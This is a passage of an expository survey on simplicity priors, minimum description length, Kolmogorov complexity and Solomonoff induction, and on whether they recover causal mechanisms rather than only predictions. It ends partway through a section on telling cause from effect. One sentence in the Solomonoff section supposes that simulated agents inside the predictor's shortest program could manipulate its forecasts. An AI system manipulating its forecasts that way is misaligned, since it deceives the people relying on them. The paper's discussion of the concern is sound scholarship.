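# Learning mechanistic causal models from black-box prediction: the role of simplicity priors

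## Prediction, mechanism and description length

A learner can predict what a system will do without knowing how the system works. Statisticians, philosophers of science and machine-learning researchers all study how to get from such predictions to an account of the parts and causes behind the data. Much of their work relies on Ockham's razor, the old principle that simplicity is a virtue in a theory. A *simplicity prior* expresses this principle mathematically by giving more weight, before any data arrive, to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. Researchers disagree about how much this preference helps a learner find the true mechanism, and about why it should help at all.

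### A sealed gearbox

The essay *Gears vs Behavior*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong, illustrates the problem using a closed box with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. The organisers of a contest collect hundreds of thousands of measurements of the crank and wheel, and the best teams merge their entries into one large statistical model that predicts the wheel's rotation very precisely. The merged model is a *black-box predictor*, meaning that its users judge it only by how well its outputs match observations. It gives them no idea what is inside the box.

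Suppose the gear on the crank has 20 teeth and the gear on the wheel has 40. In a simple row of gears, each on its own shaft, only the first and last gears determine the output speed, and each gear in between only reverses the direction. A box with three gears and a box with five therefore both turn the wheel at half the speed of the crank and in the same direction as the crank. Models of the two boxes are *predictively equivalent*, meaning that they make the same predictions on all the data at hand but differ in mechanism.

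A mechanic now replaces the third gear in each box, counting from the crank, with one that has 60 teeth. In the three-gear box, this gear is on the wheel, so the wheel slows to a third of the crank's speed. In the five-gear box, it is an intermediate gear, so the wheel turns as before. The replacement is an *intervention*, which means setting a variable from outside the system rather than observing its value. A *mechanistic causal model* states the parts of a system and how each responds to its causes, so it can also predict what happens when a part changes. The contest winner still predicts half speed for both boxes, which is wrong for the three-gear box and right for the five-gear box only by luck.

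Less drastic changes also cause trouble, such as attaching a motor that turns the crank faster than any hand did during data collection, or throwing a switch that disconnects the gears. *Gears vs Behavior* concedes that a black box can predict very well when data is plentiful and the system doesn't change. Its real-world example of a system that did change is the Phillips curve. Almost a century of records showed unemployment falling when inflation rose, and some policymakers hoped that lasting inflation would keep unemployment low. In the 1970s central banks pursued more inflation, people adjusted their expectations, and both inflation and unemployment stayed high for years. Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman had predicted the breakdown from models of how individuals form expectations and make decisions.

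Observation gives some clues about what is inside the box. If the wheel's position depends only on the crank's current position, and not on its earlier ones, the box probably contains no flywheel or other part whose state depends on past motion. But such clues rule out some mechanisms and leave others that fit the observations equally well, and without interventions there are general limits to what they can establish about causes.

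### Why a learner needs a bias

The problem arises in prediction alone, before any question of mechanism. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone predicting each morning, from previous mornings alone, whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over the eight histories, every rule is therefore wrong half the time, including the perverse rule that predicts a tasty breakfast because the last two were bad.

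This is a small instance of the *no-free-lunch theorem*. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved that no learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other if every way the world could be counts equally. A second example shows why. Suppose bowls of oatmeal differ in temperature, colour and smell, with two possibilities for each, and a learner has tasted six of the eight kinds. There are four ways to label the other two, all consistent with what the learner has tasted. Whatever the learner guesses will be right about both kinds in one of the four cases, about one kind in two cases, and about neither in the last.

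The result depends mostly on this equal counting, which amounts to assuming that the past holds no information about the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that Wolpert never justified this assumption. They keep a weaker claim that doesn't need it: for every rule that draws conclusions from data alone, there is a situation in which that rule does badly and another does well. This is enough to show that a successful learner owes its success partly to something besides the data. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one extrapolation to another when both fit the data.

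The two gearboxes pose a worse problem than the oatmeal. Later breakfasts will expose a learner's poor bias about breakfasts, but if a learner wrongly settles on three gears, no number of recorded turns of the crank and wheel will reveal the error.

### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

A learner that prefers simple hypotheses needs a way to measure simplicity. The usual measure is *description length*, the number of bits needed to write down a model, or to write down data with the help of a model, in a fixed code. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald (2004) compares three strings of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, so a one-line program can print it. The second records the tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it almost certainly has to contain the whole string. The third is irregular except that it has about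 four times as many zeros as ones, and a code that exploits this imbalance can compress it to roughly 7,200 bits.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed universal computer, one that can run any program. No algorithm can compute it in general. It also depends on the programming language, but a theorem shows that switching between two general-purpose languages changes the length by at most a constant that is the same for all strings. This constant hardly matters for very long strings, but it can change which hypothesis counts as simplest when the strings are short. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that, for any given sequence, two machines can be chosen to make the difference in complexity as large as one likes.

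Kolmogorov complexity also helps explain why the no-free-lunch average differs so much from ordinary experience. Fewer than one bit string in 500,000 has a description at least 20 bits shorter than itself, so weighting all data sets equally puts nearly all the weight on patternless ones. Real data tend to be more compressible. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, used trained neural networks to compress the labels of tables and photographs. Even with the bits for the network included, the compressed labels were far shorter than the raw ones for the photographs and most of the tables. The researchers also found that language models, even untrained ones with random parameters, assign higher probability to sequences of low complexity.

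The finding is good evidence that a bias towards simplicity suits much of the data people care about, but it does not prove that the bias is correct. Learning theory can justify a method relative to a chosen set of hypotheses, as *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues, but it cannot justify the choice of set in absolute terms. The compressibility of labels also does not help to choose between mechanisms that predict equally well. For example, a preference for short descriptions favours three gears over five, but the wheel's movements give no evidence for the smaller number.

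### The two-part code

Practical methods replace the uncomputable ideal with a more modest code whose lengths anyone can calculate. The principle of *minimum description length* (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 onwards, tells the learner to choose the hypothesis H that makes the sum

L(H) + L(D | H)

as small as possible. L(H) is the number of bits for the hypothesis, and L(D | H) the number of bits for the data D once the receiver knows the hypothesis. If H assigns probabilities to data, the natural length for the second part is −log₂ P(D | H), so that data the hypothesis makes probable get short codes. A vague hypothesis is cheap to write down but leaves much of the data to spell out, while an elaborate one has the opposite fault.

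Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, derive the same sum from Bayes's rule, by which the probability of a hypothesis after the data is proportional to P(D | H) × P(H). The most probable hypothesis maximizes this product and so minimizes its negative logarithm, −log P(D | H) − log P(H). The second term corresponds to L(H). A code for hypotheses therefore defines a prior in which every extra bit halves a hypothesis's initial weight, and the universal prior weights all programs by the same rule.

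A small example illustrates the two parts. Suppose twenty readings, taken at x = 1, 2, ..., 20, come from a straight line plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The instrument records values from 0 to 50 in steps of 0.1, so each reading has about 500 possible values, and writing out all twenty in full takes 20 × log₂ 500, or about 179 bits.

To use a curve instead, the sender transmits its coefficients and then the residuals, which are the gaps between the readings and the curve. A standard approximation, which Grünwald gives, uses ½ log₂ n bits per coefficient for n data points, or 2.16 bits here. Encoding a residual r under the normal distribution takes 4.65 + 0.72 r² bits. Each fitted coefficient absorbs about one unit of squared noise, so the squared residuals typically add up to 20 minus the number of coefficients. The sums below leave out small constants, such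 as the bits that specify the degree of the curve.

| Curve | Coefficients | Bits for the model | Sum of squared residuals | Bits for the residuals | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 4 | 18 | 106 | 110 |
| Polynomial of degree 9 | 10 | 22 | 10 | 100 | 122 |
| Polynomial of degree 19 | 20 | 43 | 0 | 93 | 136 |

The degree-19 polynomial passes through every point and has the longest code of the three. The degree-9 polynomial needs 6 fewer bits than the line for residuals but 18 more for coefficients, so its code is 12 bits longer (11.5 before rounding). In Bayesian terms, this difference corresponds to odds of about 3,000 to 1 in favour of the line.

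The learner can still move beyond straight lines as data accumulate. With 20 points, an extra coefficient shortens the total description if it lowers the sum of squares by more than 3. With 2,000 points, the coefficient takes 5.5 bits to encode, but it saves a hundred times as many bits as before by fitting a real bend in the data. Grünwald describes a case where the true curve is exponential but the code allows only polynomials. As data accumulate, MDL picks polynomials of higher and higher degree, which approximate the true curve arbitrarily closely over a fixed interval. The forecasts become excellent, but MDL never selects the exponential law because the code cannot express it.

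### Three reasons for preferring simple models

People may recommend simple models for different reasons, one of which is better prediction. In *Ockham's Razor*, Sober (2026) credits the statistician Hirotugu Akaike with a 1973 formula that estimates a model's accuracy on new data from its fit to old data and its number of adjustable parameters. If two models fit the old data equally well, the one with fewer parameters has the higher estimated accuracy.

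However, the number of parameters in a model is not always a reliable guide to how well it will predict. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, show polynomials of degree 1, 3, 20 and 1,000 fitted to data from a curve of degree 3. The polynomial of degree 20 predicts badly, as textbooks suggest it should, but the polynomial of degree 1,000 predicts about as well as the one of degree 3. A likely explanation is that the fitting procedure favours smooth curves, which gives the learner a bias that its designer did not explicitly specify.

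Even where simplicity does help prediction, the best forecast need not come from any single hypothesis. Vitányi and Li give the example of a coin that lands heads with probability either 1/3 or 2/3, where the evidence makes the first value twice as probable as the second. The best hypothesis is then 1/3, but the best forecast is the weighted average of the two values, 4/9.

A second claimed benefit of preferring simpler theories is that they are more likely to be true. In 1921 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed giving simpler equations higher prior probability. Karl Popper objected that simpler theories are often less probable. For example, every straight line is also a parabola whose squared term is zero, so the claim that some line is correct cannot be more probable than the claim that some parabola is. The objection does not apply if lines are compared only with parabolas whose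 squared term is not zero, but then the higher probability of lines is an assumption about the world that needs support. Grünwald does not make this assumption. He treats MDL as a strategy for learning from limited data, which can be a good or bad strategy without being a claim that is true or false.

The third benefit is ease of use. Doctors can apply a short decision tree at the scene of an accident, as Dubova and colleagues note, and people find simple theories easier to understand. Sober comments that the beauty of simple theories and the ease of understanding them do not show why simplicity should bear on whether a theory is true.

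A model can be simple and useful but wrong about causes, so the difference between simplicity, usefulness and causal accuracy matters in practice to anyone who wants mechanisms. Dubova and colleagues cite a demonstration with LEGO sets in which the estimated relation between price and the minimum age on the box is positive, negative or absent, depending on whether the model includes the number and weight of the pieces. Leaving variables out made the model simpler but also changed the apparent effect of age.

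A claim that a learner has found a mechanism should explain what the learner predicted well, which preference selected this mechanism over others that predict equally well, and how anyone could tell that the mechanism was right. *Gears vs Behavior* gives an example. In the nineteenth century the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times, and a table of frequencies from his records is enough to forecast further rolls. In 1979 the physicist E. T. Jaynes used knowledge of how people make dice to guess that the last cut would leave one axis slightly off and that the hollowed pips would shift the centre of mass. These two asymmetries accounted for all the bias in the white die's data, with the axis between faces 3 and 4 a little short. If Wolf's dice are ever found, someone could check that axis with calipers.

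## Solomonoff induction and the universal prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method, now called *Solomonoff induction*, for predicting any sequence that a computer program could generate. It is Bayesian prediction with the *universal prior*, which weights every program by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. Nobody can run the method, because it needs unlimited computing power, but it is still a good test of how much a preference for simplicity can help a learner find mechanisms. Its hypotheses include every mechanism that a computer can simulate, and its predictions are provably almost as good as those of any other computable method. If it fails to reveal a mechanism, the reason cannot be a narrow range of hypotheses or poor prediction.

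### Forecasting with every program

The data arrive as a sequence of bits, and before each bit the learner states a probability that it will be a 1. Most prediction problems fit this format once the observations are encoded as bits. Yudkowsky (2021), in *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, imagines a robot whose camera delivers 60 frames a second, each about 66 million bits long, and asks what probabilities the robot should give to the possible next frames.

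The hypotheses are all the programs for one fixed universal computer. Each program reads the bits so far and returns a probability for the next one. One program might always return 0.5, as if a fair coin produced the data, and another might predict alternating 0s and 1s with certainty. A program of ℓ bits starts with the weight 2^−ℓ. Usually, no program is allowed to be the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the weights at or below 1. If every string of bits counted as a program, 0 and 1 would get a half each, and 01 would add another quarter, taking the sum above 1.

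*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) defines the prior in a different way that leads to the same class of predictors. In this definition, a universal computer reads its input from a one-way tape and can't erase its output. Fair coin tosses determine the bits on the input tape, so the chance that the input begins with a particular program of ℓ bits is 2^−ℓ. The prior probability P(x) of a string x is the chance that the output begins with x. It equals the sum of 2^−ℓ over every input that makes the computer print x, excluding any input that extends a shorter one that already does so. A string therefore gets a high probability if a short program prints it or if many programs do.

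The learner then applies Bayes's rule. After each bit, it multiplies every program's weight by the probability that the program gave to that bit, so a program that gave the bit zero probability drops to zero weight. The learner forecasts the next bit by averaging the programs' forecasts, weighted by their current weights, without ever choosing a single program. The resulting probability that the next bit is 1 equals P(x followed by 1) divided by P(x).

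Some programs run forever without printing anything more, so the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 coming next can add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such an assignment a *semimeasure*. This property is relevant to the dispute about whether anyone could use the method.

### A limit on the extra loss

A standard way to score a predictor is *log loss*. The loss on each bit is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to that bit, so a forecast of 0.5 has a loss of one bit and a confident correct forecast has a loss near zero. The losses over a whole sequence add up to −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the sequence.

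Sterkenburg proves in a few lines that the mixture can never fall far behind any predictor it contains. Suppose predictor i has the weight w_i and gives the sequence x the probability μ_i(x). The mixture gives x the probability

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + ... ≥ w_i μ_i(x),

because no term in the sum is negative. Taking −log₂ of both sides reverses the inequality:

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ_i(x) − log₂ w_i.

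The left side is the mixture's total loss, and the first term on the right is the total loss of predictor i. The mixture's extra loss is therefore at most −log₂ w_i, which is ℓ bits for a program of ℓ bits. This bound holds for sequences of any length, whatever produced the data. Yudkowsky applies it to a newborn child, whose inborn wiring he puts at 75 megabytes for the sake of argument. If a 75-megabyte program predicts what the child will see as well as the child does, the mixture can lose at most 600 million bits more than that program over any length of time. Each time the mixture gives half as much probability as the program to what happens, its extra loss grows by one bit.

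Solomonoff's own bound limits the error in the mixture's probabilities. Suppose a computable random process μ produces the data, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program for μ. The squared error at each step is the squared difference between the mixture's probability and the true probability, summed over the two possible symbols, 0 and 1. The expected total of these squared errors over the entire infinite sequence is at most K(μ) × ln 2. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) derives this from the log-loss bound, using the inequality that the squared error never exceeds ln 2 times the expected extra log loss.

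For a process with a 100-bit program, the sum is at most 69. An error of 0.1 in the probability of a 1 means an equal error in the probability of a 0, and the two squared errors add 0.02 to the sum. The expected number of steps with an error of at least 0.1 is therefore below 3,500, even though the sequence is infinite. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* shows that if the learner has to name the next bit, it makes only finitely many mistakes on a computable sequence. In a random environment, even a predictor that knows μ makes mistakes, and the number of extra mistakes the learner makes grows only in proportion to the square root of that predictor's total.

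### A pattern that might stop

These bounds put few constraints on which mechanism the learner ends up believing in. Suppose the data begin 010101... and continue this pattern. A 10-bit program repeats 01 forever, while a 25-bit program repeats 01 but switches to zeros at step 1000. (The lengths are invented, but an instruction to stop at a certain step does take extra bits.) Their weights are 2^−10 and 2^−25, so the odds favour the shorter program by 2^15, or 32,768, to 1.

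For the first 999 steps, both programs predict every bit correctly and with certainty. Bayes's rule therefore multiplies both weights by 1 at each step, and the odds between the two programs stay at their prior value. The 999 bits are evidence against many other programs, but they don't favor the program that predicts an endless pattern over the other one.

At step 1000 one program predicts a 1 and the other a 0. If these were the only hypotheses, the mixture would give a 0 a probability of about 1 in 32,769, so it would lose 15 bits if a 0 appeared. It would already have lost 10 bits on the earlier steps, because it initially gave the repeating pattern a probability of only about 2^−10. The total loss of 25 bits equals the theorem's limit for a 25-bit program. From then on the mixture would predict as well as the program that predicted the 0.

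The learner recovers from a wrong guess about step 1000, but only after observing that step. The loss it incurs depends on the prior.

### From the mixture to a mechanism

Some pairs of mechanisms produce identical outputs forever unless someone intervenes. Imagine two devices that both produce 010101... One counts the steps and outputs a 0 on odd steps and a 1 on even steps. The other outputs the opposite of its previous bit. Suppose someone forces the output at step 500 to be a 0 instead of a 1. The counting device still outputs a 0 at step 501 and a 1 at step 502. The inverting device outputs a 1 at step 501 and a 0 at step 502, and it stays out of phase with the counting device from then on.

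Programs that simulate the two devices make the same forecasts as long as nobody intervenes on the devices, so the programs' relative weight never changes and has no effect on the forecast. Data that included records of interventions would separate them. Solomonoff induction only predicts from the data it is given, although an extension called AIXI also chooses actions.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, see no great loss in this. They argue that people find models satisfying but often have to revise them, and that for practical purposes only predictions matter, because decisions depend on them. This is reasonable for a learner whose future resembles its past. But deciding whether to force the output at step 500 also requires a prediction, and that prediction can't be made from the undisturbed sequence.

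Someone who wants a mechanism could take the program with the greatest weight, which is the shortest one that fits the data. But the next shortest may be just one bit longer, in which case the odds favor the shortest by only 2 to 1. Each mechanism also has more than one program. As Young notes, a universal computer can simulate other universal computers, so every machine has infinitely many codes.

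The shortest program may also describe more than the mechanism. Yudkowsky compares the universe to a library of all possible books. A short program can print the whole library, but specifying which book to read takes about as many bits as the book itself contains. Similarly, a program for everything a person sees might contain a few kilobytes of physical law and an enormous specification of where in the universe the person is. Nothing in the program marks where the laws end. The shortest program might also contain a simulated civilisation whose members work out the forecasts, and some researchers worry that such agents could manipulate the forecasts.

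### Separating structure from noise

At a 1974 conference in Tallinn, Andrey Kolmogorov proposed a way to separate a string's regularities from its accidental features. His models are finite sets of strings. One can describe a string x by describing a set S that contains it and then specifying which of the |S| members is x, which takes log₂|S| bits. For each number α, the *Kolmogorov structure function* of x gives the smallest value of log₂|S| among the sets that contain x and can be described in at most α bits.

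An example is Grünwald's irregular string of 10,000 bits, which has about four times as many zeros as ones. Suppose that exactly 2,000 of the bits are ones, and that ones are as common in the first 1,000 bits as in the rest. The figures below exclude the few bits needed to specify the string's length.

| Set that contains the string | Bits to describe the set | Bits to pick out the string | Total bits |
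|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 10,000 bits | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Those with exactly 2,000 ones | 13 | 7,213 | 7,226 |
| Those with 2,000 ones and the same first 1,000 bits | 735 | 6,491 | 7,226 |
| The string alone | 7,226 | 0 | 7,226 |

Stating the number of ones takes about 13 bits and saves 2,787. After that, each bit added to the description of the set saves only one bit in the second part. These added bits describe accidental features of the string, which *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* treats as a form of overfitting. The total length of the two parts can't fall below the Kolmogorov complexity of the string, apart from a small constant. A set that reaches this minimum is called a *sufficient statistic* because it captures all the regularity in the string.

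*An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) defines the *sophistication* of a string as the length of the shortest description of such a set. Here it is about 13 bits. A sequence of fair coin tosses has high complexity but almost no sophistication, because the set of all strings of that length captures all its regularities. A string that repeats 0001 has little complexity or sophistication. High sophistication requires many regularities that no shorter rule can summarise. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) connects sophistication with lossy image compression, in which the sender may keep the description of the set and discard the rest.

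This is the ideal version of MDL's two-part code, and *Meaningful Information* traces the connection. Because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, a computer can only produce tighter and tighter upper bounds on the structure function, and nobody can tell when a bound has reached the true value. Definitions of sophistication also allow a few bits of slack in the total code length, and *m-sophistication* (2010) notes that the result is unstable when this allowance changes. The alternative *coarse sophistication* adds the slack to the quantity it minimizes.

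Even an exact calculation would not reveal what is inside the gearbox. The best set for a noisy record of the crank and wheel contains the records in which the wheel turns at half the crank's speed, within some error. That set is the same whether the box has three gears or five.

### Recipes and explanations

Critics object that a program can print the right data without explaining them. One reason is that nothing in the code specifies which parts of the world its variables and instructions represent. A physical theory, by contrast, includes definitions of which symbols stand for mass and which for distance. A line of code that halves a number might represent a pair of gears, or it might only be a convenient step in the arithmetic. Unless someone specifies what the line represents, we cannot predict the effect of changing a gear by changing that line.

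Ashley, the sceptic in Yudkowsky's dialogue, says that when she thinks about Newtonian gravity, she builds an explanation from modular parts rather than adding one more line to a big black-box program. When a part works in one place, she expects similar parts elsewhere. Blaine, who defends Solomonoff induction, replies that the mixture contains a copy of Ashley thinking in exactly this way, and that this copy will gain weight if it predicts well. Programs can also reuse code, so once a program contains a routine for one human mind, adding a second mind takes few extra bits.

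Ashley replies that natural selection produced human beings, but population genetics does not explain how intelligence works. Likewise, if good reasoning occurs only inside some of the programs, the rule that weighs the programs is not a full account of good reasoning. Blaine concedes this and claims only that Solomonoff induction contains some principles of good reasoning and can lead a learner to the rest. That seems right, but whoever reads the winning program must still find the parts and name them.

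### Putnam's argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal method of induction that would work everywhere. The argument also applies to Solomonoff's predictor. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence by repeatedly running the predictor on the bits so far and adding a bit to which it gives a probability of at most 0.5. This sequence is computable because the predictor is. The predictor loses at least one bit at every step, while the program that constructs the sequence predicts it perfectly. Hence no computable predictor can keep its total loss within a fixed number of bits of every other computable predictor's.

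The obvious reply is to require less than full computability. Around 1970 Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin made Solomonoff's idea rigorous by including semimeasures that a computer can approximate from below. To approximate P(x), a computer runs all programs in parallel and adds a program's weight whenever its output begins with x. The running total rises towards P(x) and never exceeds it. This larger class contains its own universal mixture, so Putnam's construction no longer rules one out.

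The forecast, however, is a ratio of two such totals, and a ratio can rise or fall as both of them rise. Sterkenburg shows that no computer can approximate the forecasts from below either. A computer can at most produce estimates that eventually settle on the right value, with no way to tell when they have done so. Anyone who wants a forecast must therefore stop the computation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, to which Putnam's argument applies. If no program can make that decision, it is hard to see in what sense anyone could carry out the method.

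Defenders often treat the theory as an ideal to approximate. Yudkowsky draws an analogy to chess, where Claude Shannon described in 1950 how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power, and the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion 47 years later. Nobody could have built Deep Blue from Shannon's description alone, but it made clear what kind of work a chess program has to do. A reader commenting beneath the dialogue objects that the analogy is too favorable to Solomonoff induction, because a full search of chess is finite and Solomonoff induction is not.

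In October 2026, Li and Teng worked out how good an approximation to the mixture can be. Suppose an approximate predictor's loss is on average at most η bits higher than the mixture's, on sequences drawn from the mixture. Averaged over environments in proportion to their prior weights, the extra squared error is at most of order η. In a single environment μ, however, the total error can reach the order of K(μ) + η × 2^K(μ), and for infinitely many environments some approximations have errors that large.

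The proof relies on rare histories, which the repeating pattern can illustrate. Suppose the mixture gives a probability of about 2^−25 to a history in which 01 repeats until a zero arrives in place of a one at step 1000. A predictor could replace its next 335,000 forecasts after that history with coin tosses, and its expected total loss under the mixture would rise by only 0.01 bits. If that history occurred, though, the predictor would be guessing for 335,000 steps. Li and Teng think this may help to explain why language models do well on broad benchmarks and badly in rare situations. It is also a problem for anyone who wants to learn a mechanism, since mechanisms are most useful in unusual circumstances.

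### Charging for running time

The universal prior is uncomputable because a short program may run for an unlimited time before it prints anything useful. One response is *Levin complexity*, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length and takes the smallest sum among the programs that print the given string. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, it is computable. Once a search has found a program with a sum of, say, 40, any better program must have fewer than 40 bits and run for fewer than 2^40 steps, so the search must end.

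The same trade-off gives *Levin search*, a method for solving problems whose solutions are easy to check. In each round, a program of ℓ bits gets a fraction 2^−ℓ of the time budget, which doubles for the next round. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains that this finds a solution as quickly as the fastest program for the task, apart from a factor of 2^ℓ, where ℓ is that program's length. The factor is a tolerable 1,024 for a 10-bit program, but about 10^30 for a 100-bit program, which makes the search infeasible.

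Jürgen Schmidhuber applied the idea to prediction. His *speed prior* rests on the postulate, set out in *The New AI*, that the total prior probability of everything that no method can compute within time t is at most inversely proportional to t. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, he motivates this postulate by imagining a Great Programmer who computes all possible universes but, like any programmer, is unlikely to use vast resources on any one of them.

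*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) presents a speed prior that successfully predicts data from any random process whose probabilities a computer can estimate in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. Unlike the universal prior, speed priors are computable, but computing this one takes doubly exponential time, which makes it impractical. Schmidhuber's original speed prior predicts deterministic sequences that a program can generate in polynomial time, but whether it also predicts random ones was still an open question in 2016.

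Speed priors also assume that the universe probably takes little computation to simulate, which Yudkowsky rejects. If ordinary computers need exponentially many steps to simulate a quantum computer, then a speed prior makes a universe containing a million-qubit quantum computer as improbable as one whose laws take about a million extra bits to describe. Quantum mechanics would then have almost no probability before any evidence was considered. Yudkowsky takes this as a reason to penalize code length and not running time.

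The speed prior's penalty on running time could lead a learner away from the mechanism it is looking for. Simulating a system for a billion steps adds a penalty of about 30 bits, so a formula that gives the same result at once can be almost 30 bits longer and still have a lower total of length plus penalty. The universal prior would favour the shorter simulation, while the speed prior might favour the formula, even though the simulation may be closer to what the parts of the system do.

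### The choice of machine

The constant by which program lengths can differ between two universal computers also affects forecasts. Changing each program's length by 15 bits is enough to reverse the prediction in the repeating-pattern example. Suppose the second computer has a built-in instruction for "repeat 01 and switch to zeros at step 1000", so that this program takes 10 bits, while the plain "repeat 01" takes 25. Both computers are universal, but after the same 999 observations, a learner using the first is almost certain that the next bit is a 1, while a learner using the second is almost certain that it is a 0.

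The standard reply is that such disagreements fade. Each universal prior gives some weight to the programs of every other computer, so the bound on extra loss also applies between priors. If a computable process produces the data, the forecasts of any two universal priors converge with probability 1. In Yudkowsky's example, one computer gives a 1-bit code to a program that always predicts a 1 with 99% confidence, and a 200-bit code to a rule that learns the frequency of ones from the data. If ones and zeros are equally common, the first program falls behind by about two bits per observation, and the rule overtakes it after about 100 observations.

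Protecting the stubborn program for longer would require a computer on which every better program is enormously long. Even if the program for a fair coin were two billion bits long, the stubborn program's bad predictions would dominate for about a billion observations, which is less than a year at 60 a second. Yudkowsky answers the objection by saying that such a computer would look absurd once someone had to exhibit it. He suggests that a reasonable universal computer is one that somebody could build from a small number of physical parts.

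Young proves that, in one sense, averaging over all universal computers does not avoid the choice of computer. A weighted mixture of all the universal priors is itself a universal prior for some particular computer, and the weights are as much a matter of choice as the computer was.

Different universal priors generally converge on the same long-run forecasts, but this doesn't help a learner who has to act at step 999, before the forecasts converge. Sterkenburg adds that for any two universal priors there are exceptional sequences on which they never agree. Convergence doesn't resolve disagreements about mechanisms at all. Two learners may disagree about whether a device counts or inverts because one learner's computer has a short code for counting and the other's has a short code for inverting. Their forecasts for the undisturbed device already agree, so more data of the same kind won't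 bring their opinions about the mechanism any closer.

Sven Neth argues that the reply from convergence also conflicts with the reply from approximation, a dilemma that Sterkenburg endorses in outline. Universal priors converge because each of them gives positive probability to every computable sequence. By Putnam's argument, every computable approximation gives zero probability to some computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different ones. Their predictions can then differ forever, even on the same data from a computable source. A defender who appeals to convergence must therefore accept that the method cannot be computed, while one who appeals to approximations loses the guarantee that the choice of computer will stop mattering.

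One response is that a person's real opinions follow the universal prior and that approximations are only tools for calculating them. But it is doubtful whether a person or a machine can hold opinions that no physical process could compute. Another response is to allow only approximations that agree with one another about what is impossible. These would converge, but they would all exclude some computable patterns in advance, which the universal prior was meant to avoid.

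### Whether the theory justifies Ockham's razor

Solomonoff induction prefers short programs and predicts extremely well, so advocates often present it as a mathematical vindication of Ockham's razor. Sterkenburg, who criticized this claim in a 2018 dissertation, argues that its predictive success does not depend on its preference for short programs. The proof of the bound on extra loss requires only that each predictor have a positive weight. Other positive weights give a bound of the same form, with better guarantees for some predictors and worse ones for others.

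The link with short programs also comes from the choice of random input rather than from the predictors themselves. In Young's construction, fair coin tosses fill the input tape, so a program of ℓ bits gets the weight 2^−ℓ. Sterkenburg points to a theorem that a wide range of other computable random inputs yield exactly the same class of universal predictors. With a biased coin, for example, two programs of equal length can have very different probabilities, so the weights can no longer be interpreted in terms of length.

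Yudkowsky's dialogue offers a different defence. There are infinitely many programs, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 100 programs can have a probability of 1% or more, at most 1,000 can have 0.1% or more, and so on. Sufficiently long programs must therefore be improbable, whatever the weights are. The argument is correct but supports very little, because a prior could still make programs more probable the longer they are, up to a length of a billion bits, and only then begin to decline. In the dialogue, Ashley also notices that the argument works for any measure of complexity, as long as only finitely many hypotheses fall below each level.

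The universal prior gives Ockham's razor a precise meaning, which can settle some confusions. Yudkowsky recalls that astronomers once objected to the idea that hazy nebulae were distant galaxies, because it multiplied the number of stars. The objection fails if simplicity is measured by program length, because a program needs extra code for a new kind of object but hardly any for more objects of a kind it already contains.

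The best support for the preference is still the empirical observation that many data sets of practical interest are compressible. Sterkenburg accepts that such evidence may be important but doubts that the theory of universal prediction adds anything to it. Every computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction on some universal computer, so the advice to approximate it rules out no computable method. He thinks researchers would do better to ask which inductive bias a given method has and which data that bias suits.

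The case is weaker still for questions about mechanisms. The bounds concern forecasts, and the counting device and the inverting device make the same forecasts. Swapping the weights of their two programs would change the learner's opinion about which device is in the box, but would not change any forecast or bound.

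## Telling cause from effect by description length

The difficulty with the counting and inverting devices also arises with just two correlated variables, when we try to tell which causes the other. Some researchers try to do this by comparing description lengths, expecting a description that runs from cause to effect to be shorter than one that runs the other way.

### Two models of one table

Marx and Vreeken (2021), in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, use the altitude and temperature of cities as an example. Suppose a survey of 100 cities gives these counts (the numbers are invented):

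| | Cold | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 10 |
| Low | 20 | 40 |

Someone who thinks altitude causes temperature can summarise the table in three numbers: 40% of the cities are high, 75% of the high ones are cold, and a third of the low ones are cold. Someone who thinks temperature causes altitude also needs three: 50% of the cities are cold, 60% of the cold ones are high, and 20% of the warm ones are high. Both summaries reproduce every count. For example, the share of cities that are both high and cold is 0.4 × 0.75 = 30% in the first summary and 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% in the second. Surveying more cities would not show which is the cause, because any such table can be summarised in both ways.

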